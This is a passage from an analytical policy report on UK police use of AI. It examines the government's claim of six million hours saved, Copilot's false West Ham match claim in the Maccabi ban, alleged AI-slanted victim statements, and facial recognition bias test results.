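| £115m (all police AI and automation) | 0.052 | £19.17 |
| £141m (the £115m plus a national facial recognition system) | 0.043 | £23.50 |

The estimate is most likely based on the £115m, since ministers have usually mentioned that sum alongside the six million hours. In July, however, the Home Office's announcement on disclosure gave the estimate alongside only the £75m. At 0.052 hours per pound, £75m would free only about 3.9 million hours a year, or the time of 1,960 officers. The £115m also appears to include £11.6m for live facial recognition, which may help police catch wanted people but does little to reduce paperwork.

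Video redaction allows a rough check on the rate. The Home Office allocated £4.5m in 2025–26 to help up to 27 forces redact recordings more efficiently, according to *Police productivity* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog. If those forces achieved their share of the 990,000 hours a year that the Home Office expects all 43 forces to save, they would free about 620,000 hours, or 0.14 hours per pound, well over twice the rate in the table for £115m. But if the Home Office had to pay the same subsidy for three years to keep the software running, the rate would fall to 0.046. The estimate therefore looks cautious or slightly optimistic, depending on how many years of costs the officials counted.

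In May 2025, police chiefs asked the government for about £220m a year for three years to spend on science and technology. The NPCC said this would free 15 million hours a year, or 41,000 a day. That is 0.023 annual hours per pound of the three-year total, less than half the rate implied by the £115m. The comparison is loose because the bid covered more than AI, but the chiefs were asking for money and had no reason to play down the benefits.

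### From hours to officers

Six million hours divided by 3,000 officers is 2,000 hours per officer, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The Home Office's redaction estimate, in the same White Paper, used a working year of 1,800 hours. On that basis, six million hours would equal 3,333 officers, which is more than the government claimed, so any exaggeration must be in the figure of six million hours.

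Jones told MPs in July that England and Wales had 145,550 full-time equivalent officers in September 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Police officer numbers*. A saving of six million hours a year, spread evenly, would give each officer about 41 hours, or ten minutes a shift, which is 2% of their time.

However, the saving would have to come from the time officers spend on specific crimes, which is only part of their job. In a 2023 Home Office survey cited by the National Audit Office, officers and staff spent 65% of their time on work unrelated to a specific crime, such as patrols, training and public safety. If that share holds for officers alone, six million hours is about 6% of the time they spend on specific crimes. This is still believable only if most investigators use the tools routinely.

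It is harder to say which tools would save the six million hours. The published national estimates are roughly one million hours saved on redacting video and sound and another million on redacting text. Transcription had saved 33,000 hours by January 2026. Officers spent 532,000 hours on disclosure and case files for cases that did not proceed, but AI could remove only part of that work. The remaining hours, around four million, would have to come from uses of AI for which the government has published no national estimate.

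### The Home Office's own caveat

The Home Office described its result as "a rough approximation of magnitude". It said it could not be more precise because chief officers are operationally independent and can decide what to do with any time that AI frees, and because forces have different starting points.

Because police chiefs are independent, it is uncertain whether 3,000 officers' worth of time will reach the front line, but their independence has less effect on whether AI frees that time. Forces' different starting points directly affect how many hours AI can save. A force that bought good redaction software in 2024 has already made most of that saving, so another grant for the same purpose would free little more time.

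Taken literally, an approximation of magnitude means that the answer is closer to six million than to 600,000 or 60 million. A Treasury official could use that to decide whether the programme is worth considering, but it is too imprecise for a chief constable deciding how many posts to move.

### How the promise changed

Ministers soon dropped the caveat. The Home Office had linked the six million hours in the White Paper to the centre's first-year work on disclosure, CCTV, case files, crime recording and translation, but had not said when forces would achieve them. Other versions of the figure appeared within days. Horton (2026), in *Government’s £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing*, gave it as "up to" six million hours a year. The NPCC (2026), in *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, said AI was expected to do "more than" six million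 hours of work.

The evaluation of TOEX's translation software also found that a tool can do a lot of work without freeing up time, because forces would never have paid a person to do that work.

On 23 March, Mahmood told the Commons that the government would invest £115m in AI and automation, "saving 6 million policing hours every year". The answer, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Police efficiency*, includes no date or caveat.

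At the June launch, Jones promised to free "at least 6 million hours of police time by the end of 2028". She did not say "a year", but Jones (2026), in *Neighbourhood Policing*, a written answer given the next day, confirmed that the figure was annual and put the date at "2028-29", a financial year that ends in March 2029. If six million hours were instead the total for the two and a half years from the launch, they would equal only 1,200 full-time officers.

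She went further in the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*, saying "we are freeing up millions of hours of police time". At the same launch, she said the large pilots would start "soon".

Moving the date from an implied first year to 2028 made the promise more realistic, because pilots in up to ten forces could not free up officers' time in all 43 forces. But the words "at least" made the estimate sound firmer, and the government had published no new evidence for it.

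Totals and annual rates are easily confused, as reports of an older estimate show. The National Audit Office reports that the *Policing Productivity Review* of 2023 found potential savings of 38 million hours over five years. The London Assembly's *Letter to the Mayor on police funding and officer numbers* (2026) describes the same 38 million hours as an annual saving that forces could reach within five years, equivalent to about 20,000 officers. That would be five times as much time saved per year as in the National Audit Office's version.

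### Freed time and actual officers

The AI estimate of 3,000 officers is an amount of time, and no one will be recruited to make it up. It is easy to confuse with the government's count of extra neighbourhood officers, who are people in posts. In *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government said it had already put 3,000 more of them on the streets, as part of a plan for 13,000 by the end of this Parliament. By July, Jones was counting more than 3,100, including police community support officers, who are uniformed staff with fewer powers. The total number of officers, however, fell by 1,318 in the year to September 2025.

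Jones linked AI to the neighbourhood target in her written answer but added that technology "is not a substitute for officers". How much it helps with the target depends partly on how the saved time is spread among officers. If 200 detectives each save ten minutes a shift, they will probably use the time to catch up on other cases, and none will have enough spare time to be moved to patrol. If a unit of ten officers who only redact video needs just six after buying new software, the force can move the other four to neighbourhood work.

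Forces now have more freedom to make such moves. In the government's April 2026 reply to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, published by HM Treasury, the Home Office said it had abolished officer headcount targets from 1 April, partly because the targets sometimes led forces to put officers in support jobs. The Home Office set aside £363m for neighbourhood policing in 2026–27 and expects forces to fill those teams with officers from roles that don't need police powers.

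But a force that no longer has to maintain its headcount can also use AI to manage with fewer officers. The National Audit Office found that forces drew £276m from their reserves in 2024–25 to help balance their budgets. A chief constable short of money may reasonably leave a freed post empty, which would benefit taxpayers but put no extra officer on the street.

### Whether the pilot savings would carry over

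Multiplying the average saving per pound by the budget gives an accurate estimate only if additional spending saves about as much per pound as earlier spending did. There are several reasons to expect it to save less.

The pilots mostly covered redaction and triage, which are repetitive and fairly easy to time. Forces probably chose these tasks first because they looked promising. The Home Office applied the average from the pilots to a budget that also covers other work, including the centre's own testing and oversight.

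Applying one tool's good result to the whole budget can give a misleading estimate. According to the White Paper, robotic process automation, which is rule-following software for clerical tasks, does the work of ten officers for the cost of one. The National Audit Office's redaction figures value an officer's time at about £21 an hour, so the software would free nearly 0.5 hours per pound. Spending the whole £115m at that rate over three years would free about 56 million hours, or nearly 19 million a year, which is three times the Home Office's estimate. Forces would probably run out of suitable clerical tasks long before they ran out of money. Suitable redaction and triage work can also run out, though more gradually.

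Forces also differ in the work they do. In Harper Adams University's *Police Reform* (2026), an academic who studies rural crime welcomed PoliceAI but asked how it would improve policing in the countryside. A rural force with few cameras in its area, whose officers spend much of the day driving, may save less time than a city force with thousands of hours of CCTV.

Checking the output reduces the time saved, as it does with transcripts, and so does training. Training each of the 145,550 officers for one 7.5-hour day would take almost 1.1 million hours, or 18% of the promised annual saving. They would need this training only once, unless the software changed enough to require retraining.

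Forces will probably have to pay for licences themselves once PoliceAI's initial help ends. They spend about £2bn a year on technology, and according to the National Audit Office 97% of it goes on maintaining old systems. That leaves roughly £60m a year for new technology across all 43 forces. If a force cancels a licence it can't afford, it loses the saving.

#### Counting the same hour twice

Savings from several tools can overlap. Suppose an officer spends ten hours on a file. One tool halves the time and another, tested separately, cuts it by 40%. If the officer uses both, the first leaves five hours of work and the second takes two hours off that. The officer saves seven hours, whereas adding the two separate savings would give nine.

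Estimates for different tasks also overlap. The National Audit Office reports that 210,000 of the 532,000 hours spent on files that did not lead to a charge went on redaction. Adding a saving on those files to the national redaction saving could therefore count some of the same hours twice.

The Home Office has a separate Police Efficiency and Collaboration Programme, which is meant to save thousands of officer hours by 2028–29. The Home Office told the Public Accounts Committee that the benefits from AI would be additional to those savings. If the programme helps a force to reorganise its case-file team and PoliceAI supplies the team's software, someone will have to decide which of the two to credit with the time saved.

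#### Past programmes

The National Audit Office's report of November 2025, published two months before the White Paper, is the best evidence of whether such promises have been kept. Between 2015–16 and 2019–20 the Home Office spent £373m on a Police Transformation Programme. By the end it reported benefits of £112m, against a target of £413m. The Home Office later reported £220m of efficiency savings for 2020–21 to 2024–25 but could provide supporting details for only £25m.

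Forces have been slow to adopt even technology that works. All of them eventually took up body-worn cameras, but trials and adoption lasted 13 years. By June 2025 only six forces had started answering non-emergency calls by video, despite good results in trials. Forces are not obliged to adopt new practices, and funding often arrives late or is withdrawn. The previous government announced £234m over four years for police productivity, but the Treasury withdrew the money after the first year.

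Evidence from pilots was also limited. The College of Policing's "practice bank", a collection of new approaches for forces to copy, held 329 examples in September 2025, of which 175 were classed as untested. The College spoke to 20 forces in 2024 and found that many lacked systems for tracking the effects of new productivity measures. The Home Office's average of hours per pound must have drawn on results from forces like these.

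Modest shortfalls could together halve the estimate. If forces achieved 70% of the intended adoption, checking took a fifth of the remaining saving and overlaps took a tenth of what was left, the saving would fall from six million hours to about three million, or 1,500 officers. These percentages are illustrative, and the Home Office's average may already allow for some of the losses.

### The case for the estimate

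The government can accept much of this criticism and still defend the spending, because the programme could be good value even though the estimate of 3,000 officers was wrong. If the full annual saving were three million hours, half the estimate, it would be worth about £62m at about £21 an hour. That would repay the £115m in under two years, before counting forces' own costs.

The estimate could also be too low. Language models have improved quickly, and a 2024 pilot may understate what a similar tool can do in 2028. PoliceAI's shared testing and national purchasing should also reduce costs. The National Audit Office blamed much of the slow progress in the past on duplication and the lack of standard systems.

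More fundamentally, hours saved don't capture all the benefits of AI. The government argues that it can make investigations more thorough as well as faster, and lead to earlier guilty pleas. If software finds a kidnapper's car on the first evening, the victim benefits most, however many hours the police save.

Better searches can create work. Suppose a tool saves a detective 10 hours of watching CCTV but finds three new witnesses, whose statements take 12 hours. The detective spends two more hours on the case overall, but probably investigates it better. In *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the government said it expected police to spend some of the time saved on new leads. That is a sensible use of the time, but forces can't also use those hours to put officers on patrol.

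### How to measure the real saving

In April 2026 the Home Office was still developing a productivity measure for individual forces, and in June it was still deciding how to monitor and evaluate PoliceAI. It had promised to give the Public Accounts Committee its main measures by July, and its letter to the committee on productivity is dated 30 July (Home Office, 2026). By early December the government had apparently published no figure for the hours PoliceAI had freed.

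The pilots in up to ten forces offer a good chance to produce one. Jones promised technical assessments of how well the AI performs, but an accurate tool can still save little time if it is slow or awkward to use. Comparing hours before and after its introduction would not isolate the AI's effect, because disclosure rules, staffing and the mix of crimes are changing too.

A better trial would give the tool immediately to randomly chosen investigation teams, while similar teams in the same forces waited six months. It should assign whole teams, since colleagues share work and would soon share a useful tool. Both groups would record all the time spent on each file, from receiving the material to the final charging decision. That would include loading files into the software, checking its output and correcting anything prosecutors sent back. The trial should count every file in the teams with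 the tool, even if officers chose not to use it, because reluctance to use a tool reduces the saving in practice.

If the time per file varies a lot, with a standard deviation as large as the average, the trial would need about 400 independent files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving. Files from the same team tend to be similar, which could raise the number to around 1,400 in each group, or 28 teams with 50 files each. Detecting a 10% saving would take about four times as many files, which ten forces could probably still manage.

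Researchers would also need to check a sample of files for missed evidence, so that a team could not appear efficient by doing worse work. Duty records could show whether officers spent the freed time on patrol, other investigations or more paperwork. The forces should keep measuring for at least a year, because officers get faster with practice but may check less carefully once they trust the software.

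The Home Office could then replace its average with a measured saving for each tool and type of force, minus the time spent on training and checking. It would multiply that saving by the number of files on which officers used the tool. A chief constable could use the result to plan a rota, whether the total was more or less than six million hours.

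## False and biased AI text in police casework

The savings from AI also depend on whether officers can rely on what it writes. Many officers already have access to a language model because Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, comes with their forces' office software. By December 2026, false statements from Copilot had reached a public safety group in Birmingham, and a biased victim statement had reached a court. In Derbyshire, an officer was under criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to create evidence.

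### The West Ham match

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no official away supporters. The city council has a Safety Advisory Group, in which the council, police and others advise on safety at sports grounds. Three weeks before the match, the group had cut Maccabi's ticket allocation to zero on the recommendation of West Midlands Police.

The force later gave the group a written report to justify the ban, in which it stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos at home that evening, in a different competition, so anyone who looked up the results would have quickly found the mistake.

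In a letter to MPs, the chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), traced how the error got there:

1. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and emailed the result to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics.
2. The silver commander put it in the plan for the match.
3. On 17 September the intelligence manager repeated it at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy.
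4. The silver commander's report of 23 October passed it to the safety group, which met the next day.

The error went unnoticed for 48 days, although the force's football officer had also searched Google. Guildford did not say what that search found or whether anyone compared the two results.

West Midlands Police would have discovered the mistake if they had asked the Metropolitan Police how Maccabi's supporters behaved on their supposed visit to London two years earlier. But they spoke only to Dutch police about their experience of the club's supporters, according to Sir Andy Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. Cooke, then the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, also found that some of the force's report had bypassed its intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

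At a hearing in January, a chief inspector told the Home Affairs Committee that police treat anything they hear or read as information, and call it intelligence only after somebody has assessed it. By that definition, the claim about the West Ham match was never intelligence, even though it came from the intelligence manager and the report presented it as fact.

### How much Copilot contributed to the ban

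Later accounts disagree about what Copilot got wrong. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, wrote in an essay republished by Police Professional in August 2026 that Copilot had referred to disorder at an earlier match between Maccabi and Aston Villa. *Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the civil liberties group Liberty, described the error as false information about violence around a match in Amsterdam.

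The official record shows that Thorne was mistaken, because the false sentence named West Ham and mentioned no disorder. Cardoso was partly right. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024, also came from a Copilot query. The committee did not specify which claims.

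The force's claims about Amsterdam mattered much more than the West Ham match, because its view of what happened in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for its recommendation. Cooke compared the force's claims with official Dutch reports and interviews with Dutch police.

| The force's claim about Amsterdam | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were on duty | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
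| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Other people, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports recorded one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

At least one of these errors was human. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption", and Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers only when discussing a match in Paris. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing view. The committee agreed, and added that the force had failed to make even basic checks on its information, including information from AI.

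Cardoso's statement that the ban "was based on" hallucinated intelligence is too strong. The safety group decided on the ban on 16 October, a week before it received the report containing the West Ham match. The force also had genuine intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. But the false match had been in the silver commander's plan since September, and a letter to the group's chair on 10 October contained claims about Amsterdam that came partly from an AI search. The chair then wanted the group to use the written report for a "wholly fresh consideration" of the ban. Copilot's errors therefore helped the force defend its recommendation, though the force would probably have recommended the same thing without the West Ham match.

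### What the force told MPs

On 1 December 2025 Guildford admitted to MPs that the West Ham reference was wrong. The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban* reported that he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the reference came from an AI search. On 6 January he told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Three days later he learned that it came from Copilot, and he wrote to correct his evidence.

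The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the chief constable had not misled it intentionally. But others in the force had known about Copilot by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. A chief constable may sincerely believe that a force doesn't use AI even when the software is readily available on its computers.

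Mahmood told the Commons on 14 January that an AI hallucination was "at best" deeply embarrassing for a police force, according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). Guildford retired that month. His temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026) reported that the suspension was still in force in early March. It is unclear whether the force has since lifted it.

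In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), which investigates serious allegations against police, announced that it was investigating Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

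### The Derbyshire allegations

In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into an officer for allegedly perverting the course of justice. The force said the officer was suspected of using AI "to create evidential material in a number of cases". It had removed the officer from frontline duties but made no arrests, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). By late August, several rape convictions were under review but no charges had been brought. Apparently no outcome had been made public by early December.

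The headline of IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) goes further than the police force's statement, which did not call the evidence fake. Cardoso reported more specific allegations, neither of which would require a chatbot to invent anything. The officer allegedly told the chatbot to make victims' impact statements as powerful as possible and to write briefings that would ensure prosecutors authorised charges.

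If the allegations are true, the two kinds of document could have caused different harm. Courts use a victim's impact statement when sentencing, so a slanted one could lengthen a sentence but would not normally affect the verdict. A slanted briefing could lead to a trial that should not have taken place, although the jury would then hear the evidence for itself. A conviction under review may still be sound.

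The IOPC is also investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for allegedly using Copilot to make policy decisions, assess risks and justify decisions in criminal investigations. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the detective also allegedly entered sensitive case details. Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, on condition that nobody entered operational or personal data. The IOPC has made no finding. This appears to be a different officer from the one under criminal investigation, but the only source for that is an unsigned web summary, *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*.

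### Bias without an invented fact

The Court of Appeal case *R v Gibson* shows how a statement can become slanted. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer gave Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most impactful" victim personal statement (VPS) possible. The officer wanted it to meet the guideline's higher category of harm, and described the goal as "to achieve the highest sentence and the most tear-jerking VPS".

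The court called this "deplorable" in September 2026, but it did not reduce the 44-month sentence on that ground. The sentencing judge had relied on only two points, both of which the victim had made in her interview: that her attacker wore a balaclava and that she feared he would kill her. The officer was under investigation over this and other cases. Dolan and Hill do not name the force, so linking the case to Derbyshire would be a guess.

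A language model writes whatever best fits its instructions. If they specify a result, the model will tend to choose details that support it, put the strongest first and leave out those that weaken it. Suppose a woman says in an interview:

> He was holding a knife. He put it down when I asked. I was scared, and I haven't slept well since, though I wasn't sleeping well before.

A model told to maximise the impact might write:

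> He was holding a knife. I was scared, and I haven't slept well since.

Everything in the second version comes from the interview, so an officer who checked each sentence against the transcript would find no mistake. To notice the bias, the officer would have to read the whole transcript and look for what the statement left out. That takes longer than checking each sentence, and the software was supposed to save the officer from doing it.

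Officers can also give leading instructions without meaning to. An officer investigating the roofer from the earlier example might ask for "a summary of the evidence that he was dishonest", and a model could reasonably leave out the tile order. A better instruction would ask for the evidence on both sides.

Police could slant statements long before they had AI. Dolan and Hill point out that officers may properly write statements for witnesses, as long as the witness's own account is accurate and the witness adopts it as true. They think the court objected to the corruption of that process rather than to the technology. That seems right, but Copilot lets even an officer who writes badly produce a persuasive statement much more quickly.

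### The pause in June 2026

PoliceAI's interim director, Alex Murray, disclosed in the week of its launch that several forces had been using commercial AI tools for court statements and similar work before anyone had fully assessed the tools. He said he had told the forces to stop. Police Professional dates his warning to the week before 15 June, and Thorne's August essay describes the same intervention.

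Neither PoliceAI nor the forces appear to have published a list of the uses it covered. Reports mention court statements, other court documents and the handling of evidence. But Murray still favoured using AI to analyse CCTV, process large volumes of digital evidence and review child abuse images, so he cannot have meant every use of AI on evidence.

IBTimes UK reported that forces across England and Wales had been "ordered" to stop, but also that Murray had intervened only "in some cases". He had no power to give that order, because chief officers decide which software to use. But they had good reason to comply, because a force that ignored guidance from the CPS would risk damaging its own prosecutions. Kent Police (2026) had already cited that guidance in a Copilot procedure published in January, which banned staff from using Copilot to write or improve witness statements and case papers.

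By early December there was no public sign that Murray had lifted the pause. In August a new national course repeated much of the restriction for Copilot. According to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), officers must not use Copilot to create, review or edit evidential material unless they have specific approval. The exception matters because PoliceAI is developing an assistant for case files.

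The Court of Appeal's judgment in September carries more weight than either, because courts can refuse to rely on a statement. The judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement "in this way". They were plainly condemning leading instructions, but it is less clear whether they would also reject a statement that Copilot had drafted from neutral instructions.

Kent's procedure allowed officers to use Copilot to review witness statements and build a timeline for a briefing, but the College's course appears to forbid this without approval. Kent planned to revise its procedure every three months, so it may have since removed the difference.

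A ban on using Copilot for evidence would not have prevented the West Midlands error, because the force was advising a safety group rather than preparing a prosecution. Kent's procedure allows staff to use Copilot for intelligence research and briefings if they check the results.

### Why checking is hard

Murray said every force would have a policy requiring staff to check everything Copilot produces. The rule is sensible, but people tend to trust fluent, confident writing, especially from a tool that has usually been right. The West Ham sentence gave an exact date and a real competition, and read as if someone had already looked it up.

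If a nine-page briefing makes 60 factual claims, and each independently has a 2% chance of being false, there is a 70% chance that at least one is false. If an officer checks all 60 and catches nine in ten of the false ones, the chance that any remain falls to about 11%. This takes two hours at two minutes per claim. Skimming the briefing would be much quicker, but probably wouldn't catch a plausible false claim, such as a reference to a football match that never took place.

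Links to sources make checking faster. An officer who clicked on a link for the West Ham match would have found nothing useful. But a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, and a busy officer may see the link and assume that someone has already checked. Links also don't show what a summary has left out.

#### Keeping the instructions

Saving the instructions that officers give the model is the best protection against slanted text. The Court of Appeal could judge the officer's purpose in *Gibson* because it had the words the officer typed. Without them, it would have seen only a rather emotional statement. Asking the model afterwards how it reached its answer is a poor substitute, because it may simply generate a plausible explanation.

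Kent's Copilot users can see their chats for 60 days. Under that setting, the search of 5 September would have disappeared from the intelligence manager's screen on 4 November, two days before the match. Authorised staff can see the instructions for longer, because Kent keeps them for as long as the user's emails. Criminal cases often last many months, so officers should save the instruction and the first draft with the case. Kent reminds officers that they may have to list such material for disclosure.

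Kent checks these records only when it has a reason, such as a misconduct inquiry, so misuse that nobody suspects may stay hidden. An officer who uses a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record with the force. Dorset Police (2026) reported no disciplinary proceedings for misuse of AI between January 2023 and May 2026, but that may be because staff did not misuse it or because nobody checked. Murray said in June that he knew of no prosecutions that had collapsed because of AI, which is only partly reassuring because such cases may also have gone unnoticed.

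#### Ten minutes of training

The College launched its national course, which PoliceAI helped develop, on 25 August, more than seven months after West Midlands Police admitted its error. The course takes about ten minutes and has the slogan "Use. Check. Own." It teaches staff that they are accountable for what Copilot writes, and that they should consider the source, sense and impact of a statement before relying on it. The West Ham match seemed plausible, because the two clubs could easily have met, so staff could only have caught the error by looking for a source.

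If all 145,550 officers took the ten-minute course, they would spend about 24,000 hours in total, or the working year of 12 officers. Ten minutes is enough to explain the rules, but leaves little time to practise finding a false claim or rewriting a leading instruction. The College has apparently not published how many people have completed the course or whether they check more carefully afterwards.

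PoliceAI also planned to open a Copilot Centre of Excellence with Microsoft and Kent Police in autumn 2026, to share good practice and tested instructions between forces. By early December it had apparently not announced the opening. Shared instructions could do more than a short course to prevent slanted text, because an officer in a hurry could start from neutral wording that others had tried. They would need careful testing first, since any bias in them would spread to the forces that used them. Microsoft's involvement should help with technical problems, but the company also wants the police to use its product more, so the police should decide which uses are safe.

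## Testing AI tools for accuracy and bias

Officers can catch some of a tool's mistakes by checking its output, but their chief constable should know before they use it how often it goes wrong and for which groups of people. PoliceAI's AI Lab is supposed to test for this. By December 2026, the most detailed public test results were still for facial recognition, which Jones calls an "exemplar" for other police AI.

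### What the AI Lab plans to do

The government has described the Lab's work only in outline, in *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*. A full test would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a use, such as summarising case files.
2. Build test data that resembles British police work.
3. Run commercial products and open-source models on the same data and compare them.
4. Adjust a promising model, or its instructions, in the sandbox.
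5. Report the results to chief officers, who decide whether to use the tool.
6. Test again when the supplier updates the software.

The factsheet doesn't mention the last step, although an update can change a tool's errors without anyone in the force noticing. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that PoliceAI set a timetable for testing tools before and after forces adopt them. The brief draws on a November 2025 workshop that the NPCC and the Home Office ran with PROBabLE Futures, a university research project on AI in criminal justice.

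Finding suitable data may be the hardest part of testing these tools. People at the workshop wanted to use real police recordings and records, because tests on tidy or invented data can miss errors that occur in practice. But real files are full of victims' private details. The brief suggests that outside experts design the tests while police supply the sensitive material, and that forces share a store of anonymised or synthetic test files.

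If the Lab's staff rewrite a tool's instructions until it does well on 500 files, they have partly fitted the tool to those files, and its score on them can be misleading. They need a fresh set of files for the final test.

The NPCC promised in *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* to offer all forces the products that met the centre's "strict standards". The centre has apparently not published those standards. It should set them before it sees any results, because the national rollout planned for 2027 will tempt it to accept whatever the best product achieves.

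### One test for 43 forces

Checking shared models once on behalf of all forces, as Jones proposed, could save a lot of work. If a thorough test took 500 hours, the 43 forces would spend 21,500 hours testing separately. If PoliceAI did the test once and each force added a 50-hour local check, the total would be 2,650 hours, about an eighth as much.

The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* guidance requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. This is compatible with Jones's argument if she meant only the underlying models. A finished product adds its own instructions to a model and may give it only parts of a long file, so two products built on the same model can produce different summaries. Each force's records, settings and staff also affect the error rate.

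Accuracy and bias can also differ between versions of the same software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the Police National Database was using version 5.5 of its face-matching software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. If so, a good test result for the current version would have wrongly reassured forces using the old one.

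Essex Police made a similar mistake with live facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reported criticism that the force's equality assessment relied entirely on tests of other algorithms. The force had also planned to set its system's threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match, at 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this number came from a test of NEC software. Essex used Corsight software, which scores faces on a different scale, so the force could not tell from the NEC test how its own system would perform at 0.6.

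### Live facial recognition

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, has since tested the Corsight software separately. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused footage from the summer of 2022, when 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. The volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets. The NPL (2023) first used the footage to test NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

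NPL first added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 custody images and counted how often the software recognised the volunteers. It then removed their photographs and counted how often the software wrongly matched a volunteer to somebody else.

| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alerts in the test | Expected false-alert rate with 18,000 on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
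| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminated the false alerts but increased the share of watchlist members the software missed from about 6% to 17%. The last column is a projection that assumes a watchlist a tenth as long would produce about a tenth as many chance resemblances. College of Policing guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 for most deployments.

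False alerts fell unevenly on different groups. These are the rates with the full watchlist of 180,000:

| Group | Threshold 55 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.83% | 2.67% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 0.20% | 0.59% | 3.14% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 0.22% | 0.44% | 2.00% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.24% |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0.35% |
| All women | 0.25% | 0.79% | 4.31% |
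| All men | 0.10% | 0.25% | 1.52% |
| Aged 12–20 | 0% | 0% | 1.21% |
| Aged 21–29 | 0.73% | 1.77% | 5.54% |
| Aged 30–41 | 0% | 0.38% | 4.16% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |

NPL found statistically significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below. With a threshold of 50 and 18,000 people on the watchlist, it expected about one false alert for every 375 Black women who walked past the camera. That rate fails the College's standard, and NPL judged the system inequitable at that setting. The same software met the standard at the same threshold when the watchlist had 1,800 people.

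NPL judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the seven false alerts at that threshold involved only three people, which NPL acknowledged was too few to reveal a difference between groups. The group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of the seven in about ten walks past the camera. The risk of a false alert is therefore tiny for most people, but someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist could set one off every other time they pass the camera.

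#### A second test with a different result

The University of Cambridge tested the Essex system in the field with 188 actors in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update, compared with 89% in NPL's test. False matches were extremely rare in both tests.

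NPL's test conditions were easier in some ways. It photographed the volunteers for the watchlist on the day they walked past the cameras, whereas a real custody photograph may be years old. It also asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached. Its results varied from 84% to 93% depending on the day and place. None of this fully explains the gap, and the two teams may have tested different versions of the software. A test with a force's own equipment is a better guide to how many wanted people its cameras will miss.

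Both studies found that the system recognised Black people more often than White people, but the difference was statistically significant only in the Cambridge study. This bias differs from the bias in false alerts because it makes a wanted Black person more likely to be caught than a wanted White person.

Essex stopped using the system after receiving the Cambridge results and later resumed at a threshold of 55. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police said the Police Chief Scientific Adviser had advised against setting the threshold above 55, or below 50 without an exceptional need. Lowering it to 51 would have raised the recognition rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 0.23 points. The force also said that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This fairly describes NPL's results at 55, but not at 50 or below.

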